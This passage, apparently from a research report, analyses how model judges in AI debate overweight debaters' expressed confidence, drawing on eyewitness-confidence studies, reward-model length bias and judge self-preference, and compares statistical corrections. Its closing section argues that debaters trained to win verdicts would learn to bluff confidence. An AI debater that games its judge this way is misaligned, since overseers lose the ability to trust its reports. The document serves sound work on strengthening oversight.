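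Neither conclusion is reliable, because the two studies used different questions and answers, and the 0.97 reflects marginal validity, so it probably overstates λ. If hedging were as uninformative as Ji found in GPT-5.5 Chat's arguments, both judges would be giving it too much weight. Still, the comparison shows why a positive w alone doesn't establish overuse.

A better study would use debates with gold labels, in the debaters' original wording. Raters who don't know the right answers would score each side's expressed confidence. To control for content, the researchers would rewrite both sides in the same neutral tone and record the judge's probability for each answer. They could then estimate λ with a logistic regression that predicts the gold label from the judge's neutral-tone log-odds and the original confidence gap.

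To estimate w, the researchers would give the same judge the same debates, changing the confidence gap at random and holding the content fixed. Two precautions used by Lukassen and colleagues would help. They put most cues on the better answer as well as the worse one, because a judge biased against a cue makes mistakes only when the better answer has it. They also send the original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change anyway, to avoid mistaking random variation for bias. As the PolyJudge-Uncertain pilot showed, someone would also have to check that the rewritten hedges sound natural and leave the claims unchanged.

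Some researchers have checked whether judges' preferences are warranted by comparing them with people's preferences. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed two people 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This suggests that those four judges favor Markdown more than people do. A similar check for confidence in a debate would have to compare verdicts with gold labels, because people may overvalue confidence too.

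The study wouldn't have to be very large. If the more confident side is right in 60% to 70% of debates, about 400 to 500 debates with a clear confidence gap would be enough to estimate λ to within roughly 0.2. Researchers would need somewhat more if the regression also includes content. They would also need a sample of that size for each kind of debate they compare, such as debates with assigned sides and debates where the debaters choose their own.

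## What happened when jurors were told to discount confident witnesses?

In the main experiment on this question, the warning more than halved convictions but didn't help jurors tell strong eyewitness evidence from weak. The warning also covered subjects other than confidence. Still, eyewitness testimony is the best-studied human case of adjusting for confidence, because psychologists have measured both how well a witness's confidence predicts accuracy and how jurors respond to warnings about confidence.

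### Why courts came to distrust confidence

US courts once treated a witness's confidence as a sign of accuracy. The Supreme Court endorsed this view in *Neil v. Biggers* in 1972 and reaffirmed it a few years later, but psychologists found little support for it. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a review in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy.

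DNA testing then showed how often confident witnesses had been wrong. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that DNA testing had overturned 349 convictions, and that mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to over 70% of them. In 1985, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. But when she first picked out his photograph, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Her confidence grew after the police told her she had chosen well.

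In 2012, New Jersey's courts released the Henderson instruction, named after the case that led to it, for judges to read to jurors. It describes confidence as "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy", but acknowledges that some research has found highly confident witnesses to be more accurate. Georgia's Supreme Court had already advised trial judges in 2005 to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty. Massachusetts later adopted a narrower warning, which stresses that certainty is especially doubtful if the witness didn't express it at the first identification.

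### When a witness's confidence predicts accuracy

Wixted and Wells argue that most of these courts failed to distinguish confidence at the first identification from confidence at trial. They find that initial confidence is highly informative under what they call pristine conditions. Under these conditions, the lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect and warns the witness that the culprit may be absent. The witness states their confidence immediately, before anyone can comment on the choice.

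In 15 experiments, volunteers watched a mock crime and then viewed a lineup. In the combined results, when volunteers picked the suspect with 0–20% confidence, the suspect was the culprit 63.7% of the time. At 90–100% confidence, the figure was 97.1%. If the two groups were equally common, a juror who ignored confidence would treat every identification as about 80% reliable. That is too low for the confident witnesses and too high for the hesitant ones, so ignoring confidence can put innocent suspects at risk as well as free guilty ones.

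Earlier researchers had missed this partly because they relied on correlations. Wixted and Wells obtained the original data from three older experiments, where the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.37. Yet accuracy rose from 61.4% at the lowest level of confidence to 97.0% at the highest. A correlation can be low because few witnesses report the most informative levels of confidence. Suppose 90% of witnesses say they are 60% sure, the rest say they are 99% sure, and both groups are right exactly as often as they say. The correlation is about 0.24, even though the second group is almost always right. Someone evaluating debaters could make the same mistake by reporting only a correlation.

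The 97% figure also depends on what counts as an error. Police already know that the fillers in a lineup are innocent, so Wixted and Wells count only picks of suspects. Suppose 85 of every 100 confident picks are correct and the other 15 come from six-person lineups without the culprit. In a fair lineup, only about one in six of those 15 witnesses, or 2.5, will pick the innocent suspect. Confident identifications of suspects are then correct in 85 of 87.5 cases, or 97%.

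Evidence from real investigations also suggests that confident witnesses are more accurate. In a Houston police study, highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. With five fillers for each suspect, 17 filler picks imply about three picks of innocent suspects, so about 69 of the 72 suspect identifications (96%) were probably right. Researchers used a statistical model to estimate that low-confidence identifications were closer to 50% accurate. These estimates assume that the lineups were fair, which the researchers checked for 30 of the 348.

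A witness's confidence at trial is much less useful than their confidence when they first identify a suspect, because feedback in between can change it. In experiments, telling mistaken witnesses something like "Good, you identified the suspect" raised their confidence by about a standard deviation. It raised accurate witnesses' confidence less, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. It also changed how sure witnesses remembered being when they made the identification. Thompson wrote in 2000 that she had been "completely confident" when she picked Cotton's photograph. Wixted and Wells conclude that juries should ignore confidence expressed at trial.

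In the terms used for debaters, feedback raises the credence of a witness like Thompson without improving her memory of the culprit, so her wording can be sincere and still be a poor guide to correctness. Removing assertiveness wouldn't fix this, because the feedback weakens the link between correctness and credence. Unfair lineups can also weaken that link. In one experiment, witnesses at the highest level of confidence were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% with biased ones.

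### Doubts about the new synthesis

In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) agree that confidence at trial is unreliable and that low initial confidence is a warning sign, but they object to treating high initial confidence as close to a guarantee of accuracy. Wixted and Wells had cited Garrett's research on DNA exonerations as showing that most of the mistaken witnesses started out with low confidence. Berkowitz and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether most did. Of the 161 trials with records, 34 (21%) included testimony that the witness had been unsure at first. The total rises to 91 (57%) when other problems are counted, such as witnesses who had first picked a filler or nobody. Only four cases had a full recording of the identification procedure.

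Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that a memory can be contaminated before the first lineup. They imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and later decides that a mugshot in a newspaper shows his attacker. When he then picks the same man from a police lineup, he may be very confident because of the newspaper. Witnesses also differ in ability, and in one study, people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence*, accept the strong claims about confidence for witnesses as a group, but warn that those claims may mislead anyone evaluating a single identification.

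Many police lineups also fall short of pristine conditions. Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, analysed a 2011 survey of 619 US police agencies. Only about 31% of photo lineups were run by an officer who didn't know who the suspect was, and officers documented the witness's confidence for 76.2% of identifications. However, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund argue in a commentary that confidence can be informative even when conditions aren't pristine, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*.

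The dispute is mostly about how much weight initial confidence deserves in real cases. Neither side's evidence supports giving it none.

### Scepticism without sensitivity

A warning about eyewitnesses can make jurors more sceptical, so that they doubt all witnesses more, or more sensitive, so that they get better at telling strong testimony from weak. Scepticism lowers the log-odds of conviction by the same amount whatever the quality of the evidence, while sensitivity makes the verdict depend more on that quality.

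*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested the Henderson instruction on 335 adults recruited online. Each participant watched a video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the strong version, the police ran the lineup well. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, used only five photographs and told the witness she had chosen correctly. The judge then read either the Henderson instruction or a shorter one modelled on Florida's, which doesn't explain how memory and lineups can go wrong. The table shows the share of participants who voted to convict.

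| Instruction | Weak identification | Strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 26% |
| Henderson | 9% | 12% |

Each column shows the scepticism, with convictions falling by 14 percentage points whether the identification was weak or strong. Each row shows the lack of sensitivity, with a 3-point gap between weak and strong evidence under both instructions. The gap was not statistically significant in either case, so participants showed little sensitivity to begin with.

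The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the Henderson instruction made jurors more sceptical than that it left their sensitivity to the strength of the evidence unchanged. Papailiou and colleagues report a large standard error for the change in sensitivity, so their result is compatible with the instruction multiplying the odds ratio between strong and weak evidence by as much as four, or cutting it to about a third.

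An instruction can also make jurors less sensitive to the strength of eyewitness evidence. Papailiou and colleagues describe an earlier test of the *Telfaire* instruction, a common warning from the 1970s. It cut convictions on strong identifications from 41% to 7%, while convictions on weak ones were 3% with or without it. In another experiment, students given standard instructions convicted around 30% of the time whether the testimony was strong or weak. Students who saw 24 slides on how to assess eyewitness evidence convicted 55% of the time on strong testimony and 16% on weak. The slides increased sensitivity, since they raised convictions when the testimony was strong as well as lowering them when it was weak.

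Papailiou and colleagues suggest that jurors may take a long warning from the judge as a hint that this particular witness is unreliable. The slides seemed to come from the researchers and were shown before the trial materials, so students had no reason to take them as a hint about the witness. The length of the warning could also matter, since the Henderson version took about 15 minutes to read, compared with 5 for the standard one, in a trial of roughly 35 minutes.

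Later tests have given mixed results on whether the instruction changes verdicts. In *Henderson Instructions*, 468 adults eligible for jury service watched a simulated trial. The instruction made them more sceptical of the identification but didn't change their verdicts. *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom* describes an experiment with 79 juries that deliberated. The instruction changed neither individual nor group verdicts, although the juries convicted more often when the police had followed good procedures. These jurors were already sensitive to lineup quality, unlike those in Papailiou and colleagues' experiment.

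Better wording may make jury instructions more effective. *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* reports that a modified Henderson instruction made jurors more sensitive to conditions such as how good a view the witness had, while the original had no effect on their decisions. Expert testimony increased jurors' scepticism in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995, but increased their sensitivity in only 2 of the 8 where researchers could assess it, according to a summary in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*.

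*Keep it simple* tested confidence itself, whereas the other experiments concern eyewitness evidence in general. Potential jurors saw photo lineups and statements of confidence that a witness had made either immediately or much later in court. At first, they thought the suspect more likely to be guilty when either kind of confidence was high. Part of the Henderson instruction reduced the effect of high confidence in court, and a simple directive from an expert was even better at getting participants to consider the timing. So people may be able to discount confidence selectively if they are told which kind to discount.

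### When a confident witness makes a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments with college students on how exposed errors affect a witness's credibility. In one, described by the British Psychological Society, two witnesses gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants initially found the confident one more credible. After participants learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

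Participants seem to have inferred that the confident witness's certainty was a poor guide to what they knew. If participants had only counted errors, the shared mistake should have hurt both witnesses equally. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion from two further experiments. They argue that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about a speaker's calibration, and then rely on the calibration. This ability seems to develop with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers, but children aged five and six did not.

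These results suggest that human judges could discount one debater's confidence without discounting everyone's, if they can see that debater's mistakes. But one mistake about a side detail is weak evidence about a speaker's calibration, and the experiments measured how credible participants found the witnesses, not whether they believed the right one. Evaluators also cannot assume that model judges would respond the same way, since one model in Zhang and colleagues' tests identified the source with the better record but did not rely on it.

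### How debaters differ from witnesses

A juror decides whether the evidence against one defendant is strong enough, while a debate judge compares two sides. General scepticism therefore matters less in a debate, because if a judge lowers the log-odds of both debaters' claims by the same amount, the comparison between them doesn't change.

Instructing jurors also differs from applying a regression correction. Jurors may ignore a warning or apply it to evidence it doesn't cover, while full adjustment removes a specific estimated amount from each verdict. The Henderson experiments can't show what full adjustment would do, because most of them varied the quality of the identification, not the witness's confidence. They do show why an evaluator should check whether an adjustment improves accuracy, and not only whether it makes confident arguers win less often.

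The accuracy figures for witnesses don't carry over to debaters either. Part of the 97% comes from lineup fillers, which expose most mistaken picks before trial, and debates have no equivalent. Witnesses also usually make their mistakes in good faith, whereas training rewards a debater for winning verdicts over many debates. If the debater learns to bluff, a λ estimated before training may be too high afterwards.

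## How can earned certainty be separated from unearned assertiveness?

An evaluator needs more than the wording to tell earned certainty from unearned assertiveness, because a debater can write "certainly" out of habit as well as on the basis of evidence. The extra information can come from gold labels, access to the debating model, or a record of how often each debater has been right. Rewriting the arguments requires none of this information, but it removes both earned and unearned confidence.

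### Subtract only the excess weight

With gold labels, an evaluator can keep the part of confidence's effect that is evidence and subtract the rest. The judge first assesses both arguments in a neutral tone, which gives a content score s in log-odds. A logistic regression on the labelled debates then predicts which side was right from that score and the original confidence gap d:

log-odds that debater 1 is right = a + ks + λd.

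Here a corrects for a judge that favours one position, and k corrects for a judge that reads too much or too little into content. If a is close to 0 and k is close to 1, the only error left to fix is the difference between the judge's weight w and the warranted weight λ. The evaluator estimates w by changing the confidence of finished arguments, then computes

corrected log-odds = judge's log-odds − (w − λ)d.

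In the earlier worked example, λ was ln 4 and w was ln 9. Suppose only debater 1 sounds confident, and the content favours debater 2 by 6 to 1. The judge's odds on debater 1 are 9/6, or a 60% chance. Subtracting ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81 from the log odds brings the odds to 4/6, or 40%. Full adjustment, which subtracts all of w, would bring them to 1/6, or 14%.

The corrected judge picks debater 2 and has a 60% chance of being right, up from 40%. With content this strong, one debate in seven is of this kind, so accuracy over all debates rises by 2.9 percentage points. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proves a general version of this result. When a correction changes verdicts, accuracy rises by at least the average of twice the new probability's distance from 50%, counted over the changed verdicts, minus an allowance for any remaining calibration error.

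Estimating w takes care because a model that rewrites an argument to sound confident usually changes other things too. It may fix the spelling or tidy the paragraphs, and the judge may reward that. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting twice. A language model makes a hesitant argument confident, then makes the result hesitant again, and the evaluator compares the judge's log-odds for the two rewrites. Both rewrites have tidy spelling, so its effect cancels out. The method was designed for reward models, but it works the same way for a judge.

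Suppose the judge's log-odds are −0.5 for the original, 1.0 for the confident rewrite and −0.1 for that rewrite made hesitant again. The confident rewrite scores 1.5 higher than the original, but 0.4 of that came from tidying, which is the difference between the original and the version made hesitant again. Comparing the two rewrites with each other gives an effect of 1.1.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their influence on the score simply adds to that of the target feature. Rewriting for confidence could easily violate the first condition. If the rewriter changes "most leases" to "all leases" whenever it adds confidence, and "all" back to "most" whenever it removes confidence, the two versions make different claims and the difference doesn't cancel. Adding confidence to hesitant arguments can also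 have a different effect from removing it from confident ones, so a single w may not describe both.

A statistically significant w may still be too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues ran 88 tests for bias on a specialised kind of judge. Of these, 81 were significant, but only 43 showed a cue changing more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance.

### What happens when evaluators correct against labels

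*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* describes the most recent implementation of a correction against labels. The method searches for groups of comparisons in which a model judge's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, such as those where the first answer is longer, and adjusts the probabilities to match the labels within each group. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average across five datasets, and the corrected judge matched or beat Dubois and colleagues' length control on every one.

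That isn't a clean comparison of partial and full correction, because the method also fixes errors unrelated to length. The labels are mostly human preferences, and the researchers didn't test expressed confidence, but an evaluator could add the confidence gap as another feature. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't identify whether a feature causes the judge's errors, but an evaluator doesn't need to know this to find the right answer.

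A simpler correction can work with few labels. Maia Polo and colleagues improved their judges' accuracy and calibration with between 20 and 320 human labels. Most of the gain came from rescaling the judges' probabilities, and less from adding features such as length. An evaluator with a few dozen labelled debates should therefore estimate a and k before attempting λ. Estimating λ to within about 0.2 takes 400 to 500 debates, and even then the 40% in the example could be anywhere from 35% to 45%.

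Whatever the estimates are, the evaluator should compare no correction, partial correction and full correction on labelled debates that played no part in the fitting. No published study seems to have done this for confidence, but Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, provide a similar comparison for length. One correction subtracts a small fixed penalty for each character. Another estimates the reward that length alone predicts and subtracts all of it. These are the accuracies for FsfairX, a reward model with 7 billion parameters:

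| Test | No correction | Fixed penalty | Full removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.7% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 71.3% | 73.0% | 71.3% |
| RM-Bench, better answer has the more elaborate style | 88.4% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| RM-Bench, worse answer has the more elaborate style | 49.8% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

Full removal did best on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench it gained nothing overall. There, the reward model went from favouring elaborate answers to penalizing them. If it had become neutral about style, accuracy would have been similar in the last two rows. It overcorrected possibly because longer answers were often better in the data used to estimate the correction, so the regression counted some of their quality as an effect of length. The fixed penalty isn't an estimate of the warranted weight either, so its success on RM-Bench may be partly luck.

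Researchers disagree about whether a reward model that loses accuracy after full removal has become worse at judging quality. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model so that its scores were as unrelated as possible to the scores predicted from length. Its accuracy fell on the 58% of test pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, rose on the rest, and fell slightly overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model had stopped using length as a shortcut and was no worse at judging quality. That is plausible if people like long answers for bad reasons. If people prefer long answers because they are more complete, the model lost useful information. Researchers could find out which is true with gold labels, but not with labels that only record preferences.

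*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. Some reward-model methods are designed to avoid this. ODIN splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part, according to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025). *CoLD* (2025) describes a newer method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, which makes the same split but recombines the parts in proportions that depend on the query. Length can then count for more when the query asks for a full explanation than when it asks for a date. The equivalent for confidence would be a separate λ for each kind of question, which would require more labels.

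Partial correction fails when the estimates no longer fit the debates. λ can change with the debaters, the topic, the round, and training on the corrected verdicts. w is specific to one judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from a small Qwen model, but 12% to 15% from several MiniMax models. Confidence may also have a different effect at low levels than at high ones. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steeply with length for short answers and then levelled off, which a single coefficient can't capture.

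### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Model judges often prefer their own answers, and researchers have had to work out how much of that preference is justified. A strong model often picks its own answer because that answer is correct, so subtracting all self-preference would penalize strong models for being accurate.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two with gold labels. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others on maths, factual and coding questions. The researchers then looked only at comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two figures:

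- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of a judge's votes for itself that were correct.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is how often a judge voted for itself when its own answer was wrong and the other was right.

On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 96.6% on the legitimate ratio and 86% on the harmful one. Both can be high because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one. If its answer is right in 96 of 100 comparisons, and it votes for itself in those 96 and in three of the other four, 97% of its votes for itself are correct. Similarly, a judge could be right nearly every time it sides with a confident debater and still miss most confident errors. An evaluator should calculate both ratios for confidence.

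Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, combine the two kinds of error in one formula. Adapted to debates in which only one side sounds confident, it becomes

bias = P(confident side wrong) × average probability the judge gives that side when it is wrong − P(confident side right) × average probability the judge gives the other side when the confident side is right.

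Roytburg and colleagues call the first product "unearned credit" and the second "unrecognized merit". In the worked example, the confident side is right in 80% of such debates. With content that favours one side by 6 to 1, the figures in percentage points are:

| Correction | Unearned credit | Unrecognized merit | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ratio of 9) | 13.1 | 5.8 | +7.3 |
| Partial (ratio of 4) | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
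| Full (ratio of 1) | 4.9 | 19.6 | −14.7 |

Full adjustment gives the least credit to debaters who are confident but wrong, so an evaluator who counts only harmful preference would rate it best. But it leaves twice as much merit unrecognized as partial correction does. Even the ideal judge gives some credit to confident debaters who are wrong, because it can't identify them in advance.

A judge may also vote for a wrong confident argument just because the question is hard. Roytburg and colleagues point out that this affects measurements of harmful self-preference, in which a judge favors its own wrong answer, because a model is likely to judge badly on questions it answered wrongly. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for it. In reproductions of four earlier papers, this baseline accounted for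 an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the findings remained statistically significant. For confidence, the natural baseline is how often the judge picks the same wrong argument when it is written in a neutral tone.

### Control only for the residual

If gold labels are unavailable but the evaluator can query the debating model, it may be possible to measure assertiveness directly. The evaluator asks the model the question many times outside the debate, with no assigned side. The share of its answers that agree with the claim it later defends is an estimate K̂ of its credence in that claim. A regression then predicts expressed confidence from the estimate:

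C = α + βK̂ + R.

The residual R is how much more confident the debater sounds than is normal for its credence. The evaluator uses R in place of C when adjusting the verdict:

corrected log-odds = judge's log-odds − w(R₁ − R₂).

Suppose raters score confidence from 0 to 10, and the regression predicts a score of ten times the credence. Both debaters score 9, but debater 1 has a credence of 0.9 and debater 2 has a credence of 0.5. Full adjustment changes nothing because the confidence gap is zero. The predicted scores are 9 and 5, however, so the residuals are 0 and 4. If the judge adds 0.3 to a debater's log-odds for each point of confidence and finds the content evenly balanced, subtracting the residuals' effect adds 1.2 to debater 1's log-odds and raises its chance from 50% to 77%. This is the verdict the judge would have given if each debater had sounded as sure as is normal for its credence,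 so the method can recover information that bluffing hides.

The regression should be fit to all the debaters together, with one shared intercept α. If each debater had its own intercept, one that always wrote "certainly" would have a residual of zero every time, because its intercept would absorb its bluffing.

Token probabilities show how likely a model was to choose each answer, so they can be used to estimate its credence with less computation than repeated sampling. But they can mislead if the model has already written out its reasoning. When Maia Polo and colleagues measured how sure their judges were, they found that the probabilities leaned towards the verdict that fitted the reasoning a judge had just written, so they sampled 50 reasoned judgments instead. The problem is worse for a debater, which has usually just written a one-sided case. The evaluator should therefore measure a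 debater's credence before telling it which side to defend.

Noise in the estimate leaves some earned confidence in the residual. Suppose true confidence is C = βK + A, where assertiveness is unrelated to credence, and the estimate is K̂ = K + e, where e is random error. Let r be the reliability of the estimate, which is the variance of K divided by the variance of K̂. The regression finds a slope of rβ instead of β, so the residual, apart from a constant, is

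R = A + (1 − r)βK − rβe.

The middle term is earned confidence that the evaluator will subtract by mistake. If credences average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15, an estimate from ten samples per question has a reliability of about 0.55, so 45% of the earned part stays in the residual. Fifty samples reduce that to 14%. If the estimate were pure noise, all of the earned part would stay in the residual and the method would become full adjustment.

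*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a related effect. Preferences in the simulation depend only on content, but the reward model receives the answer's length and a noisy measure of its content. Because length and content share a hidden cause, the model gives length some weight, so padding an answer raises its reward. The paper treats this weight as an error, but for a judge that has only the noisy measure, length does help predict content until someone starts padding. Noise in the content score is therefore less of a problem for partial correction, where λ is meant to include whatever confidence adds to the judge's imperfect reading.

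Residual control has two further weaknesses. First, if debaters exaggerate more on claims they believe, the regression will attribute some of the exaggeration to credence and leave it in the verdict. Second, even a perfect estimate of credence measures only what the debater believes, and a model can give the same wrong answer 50 times out of 50. Without gold labels, the evaluator can't check whether the judge gives the right weight to sincere confidence.

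An evaluator with a good estimate of credence could also show it to the judge, or skip the debate and use the model's most common answer. But a debate is meant to check a model's answer without having to trust it.

### Translate confidence using each debater's record

A debater's past claims show how often it is right when it says "certainly". The evaluator groups the claims by the marker or confidence level the debater used, calculates the share that were right in each group, and gives the judge the relevant share with the argument.

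In the earlier example of two equally accurate debaters, the cautious one was right on 82% of the claims it marked "certainly" and the bold one on 70%. If they disagree and both write "certainly", the wording alone favours neither. With their records, the odds on the cautious debater are

(0.82 / 0.18) / (0.70 / 0.30), or about 2 to 1,

which is a 66% chance before the judge looks at the content. The calculation assumes that exactly one of them is right and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. A debater that writes "certainly" every time gets the same number every time, so bluffing gains it nothing. Lin and Hooi's Platt scaling used the same idea for numerical confidence.

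The method needs a lot of data. If a debater has used a marker 25 times and was right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. With 100 uses it is about 8. Four markers and five topics would take 500 labelled claims per debater just to reach 25 in each group. For small groups, the evaluator can pull the figure towards the average for all debaters:

estimated accuracy = (number right + m × average accuracy) / (number of claims + m).

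Here m is the number of claims the average is weighted as. A debater that has been right 5 times out of 5 has a raw record of 100%, but if the average is 70% and m is 10, the estimate is 80%.

A debater's track record can mislead when the topic changes. Suppose its claims marked "certainly" are right 90% of the time about leases and 60% of the time about medicine. If four-fifths of those past claims were about leases, its overall record is 84%, well above its 60% accuracy on medicine. A record can also mislead if it comes from a different setting, such as answers given without an opponent.

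New debaters have no record, and each new version of a model is partly a new debater. Assigning newcomers the average record is reasonable when they have no reason to exploit it. Otherwise, a debater with a bad record could return under another name, so it is safer to start newcomers with a below-average record.

A judge who counts the same evidence twice, once in the argument and once in the record, can reach a wrong verdict even if the record is correct. With enough labelled debates, the evaluator can check for this by using the gap between the debaters' record-based log-odds as the confidence gap d in the regression for λ. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the record should get its full weight alongside the content score, and a smaller one would show that the two overlap.

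Judges may also ignore the number, as one model in Zhang and colleagues' tests ignored its sources' records. Adding the record's contribution to the judge's log-odds afterwards avoids this.

### Rewrite the arguments and average the verdicts

An evaluator can also have a language model rewrite each argument at several levels of confidence, then have the judge assess every combination. Three levels per debater give nine combinations, or 18 if the judge sees each one in both orders. Because the content stays the same, comparing verdicts across the levels isolates the direct effect of wording, and averaging the verdicts cancels it.

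The average should use log-odds rather than probabilities. In the earlier debate, content favours debater 2 by 6 to 1, and the judge multiplies a debater's odds by 9 for sounding confident. With two confidence levels per debater, the judge gives debater 1 a 60% chance when only debater 1 sounds confident, 14% in each of the two versions where both sound equally confident, and 2% when only debater 2 sounds confident. Averaging these probabilities gives 23%, but averaging the log-odds gives 14%, which is the verdict on content alone.

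Full adjustment also gives that 14%. Rewriting has removed the earned confidence, because every argument now appears at every confidence level whether or not its author had evidence. To restore it, the evaluator has to measure the original confidence gap, d, and add λd to the average. With λ = ln 4, the answer returns to 40%, the same result as subtracting the excess weight. This method doesn't require an estimate of w, but it requires rewriting every new debate, whereas subtraction needs rewrites only for the debates used to estimate w.

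The evaluator could instead add a sentence to each neutral argument, such as "This debater is right on 82% of the claims it makes this firmly." Human readers may find that easier to use than a numerical correction. But the judge then decides how much weight to give the sentence, which is the original problem in a different form.

When a judge doesn't respond evenly to confidence, its average score across versions of an answer depends on which confidence levels those versions express. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative scores. Averaging over plain and hedged versions could then give a different result from averaging over plain and emphatic ones.

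Removing a stylistic cue can make a judge rely on something else. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to stop model judges from recognizing their own answers to questions about long passages. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when the answer was wrong. But when the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in its own style, this harmful self-preference went up. They conclude that once the styles matched, the judge favoured the answer it agreed with. In a debate, a neutral tone could similarly make the judge rely more on its prior opinion and no more on the arguments.

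Mahbub and Feng also had people compare 500 original and altered answers, and the raters found the two versions equal in quality. Rewrites that change an answer's expressed confidence need the same check.

Some newer methods remove the influence of style inside the judge. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of responses that differed only in whether they were formatted in Markdown or plain text to find the internal features of reward models that respond to formatting, then switched those features off. When the worse answer had the more attractive style, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Shinoda and colleagues instead fix style-related neurons at their typical values, and describe the result as an estimate of the controlled direct effect.

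Both methods require access to the judge's internals and remove a cue whether or not it is informative. Markdown is also easy to remove, since a program can delete the symbols without changing any words.

### What each method needs

| Method | Gold labels for debates | Access to the debating model | Record for each debater | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract only the excess weight | Yes | No | No | The estimates may not fit new debates or a new judge |
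| Control only for the residual | No | Yes | No | Noise in the credence estimate removes earned confidence |
| Translate using a record | No, but past claims need labels | No | Yes | Small samples, new topics and double counting |
| Rewrite and average | No | No | No | Removes all earned confidence |
| Rewrite, then restore confidence | Yes, or a record | No | Yes, or gold labels | Rewrites may change the claims |

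An evaluator who has no labels, model access or records can't estimate λ, but can work out how large it would have to be to change the verdict. In the running example, the equal-tone verdict favours debater 2 by 6 to 1. Debater 1 should win only if its confidence multiplies its odds by more than 6, so the confident side would have to be right more than 86% of the time when the content is balanced. If that seems implausible, debater 2 should win. The evaluator can also report a range for the probability that debater 1 is right, from 14% to 60%, which covers every λ from zero up to the judge's weight.

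When the raw and equal-tone verdicts favour the same side, partial correction between them won't change the winner. When they differ, the judge can ask the confident debater for the clause or quotation behind its "certainly", then check that instead of relying on tone. Adding judges helps less because their errors tend to coincide. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority votes were less reliable than they would have been with independent errors. If the evaluator can label only a few debates, those where the two verdicts differ are the most useful for learning which verdict to trust when they disagree, but a general estimate of λ needs a random sample.

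## What happens when debaters are trained on adjusted verdicts?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained debaters on confidence-adjusted verdicts. Related training experiments and reasoning about incentives suggest that debaters will learn to bluff if confidence wins verdicts, and that full adjustment removes the reason to bluff without giving them a reason to be honest. Scoring their stated confidence against known answers gives them that reason. Any correction needs to be tested again after training, because one that works on debates from before training can do harm on later ones.

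### The case for giving confidence no weight

If sounding sure still wins verdicts after partial correction, and costs nothing, debaters trained to win will learn to sound sure about everything.

In the running example, content favours debater 2 by 6 to 1, and a partially corrected judge multiplies a debater's odds by 4 for sounding confident. Debater 1 can therefore sound confident to raise its chance from 14% to 40% if debater 2 hedges, or from 4% to 14% if debater 2 also sounds confident. Sounding confident helps debater 1 whatever debater 2 does, and whether or not debater 1 is right.

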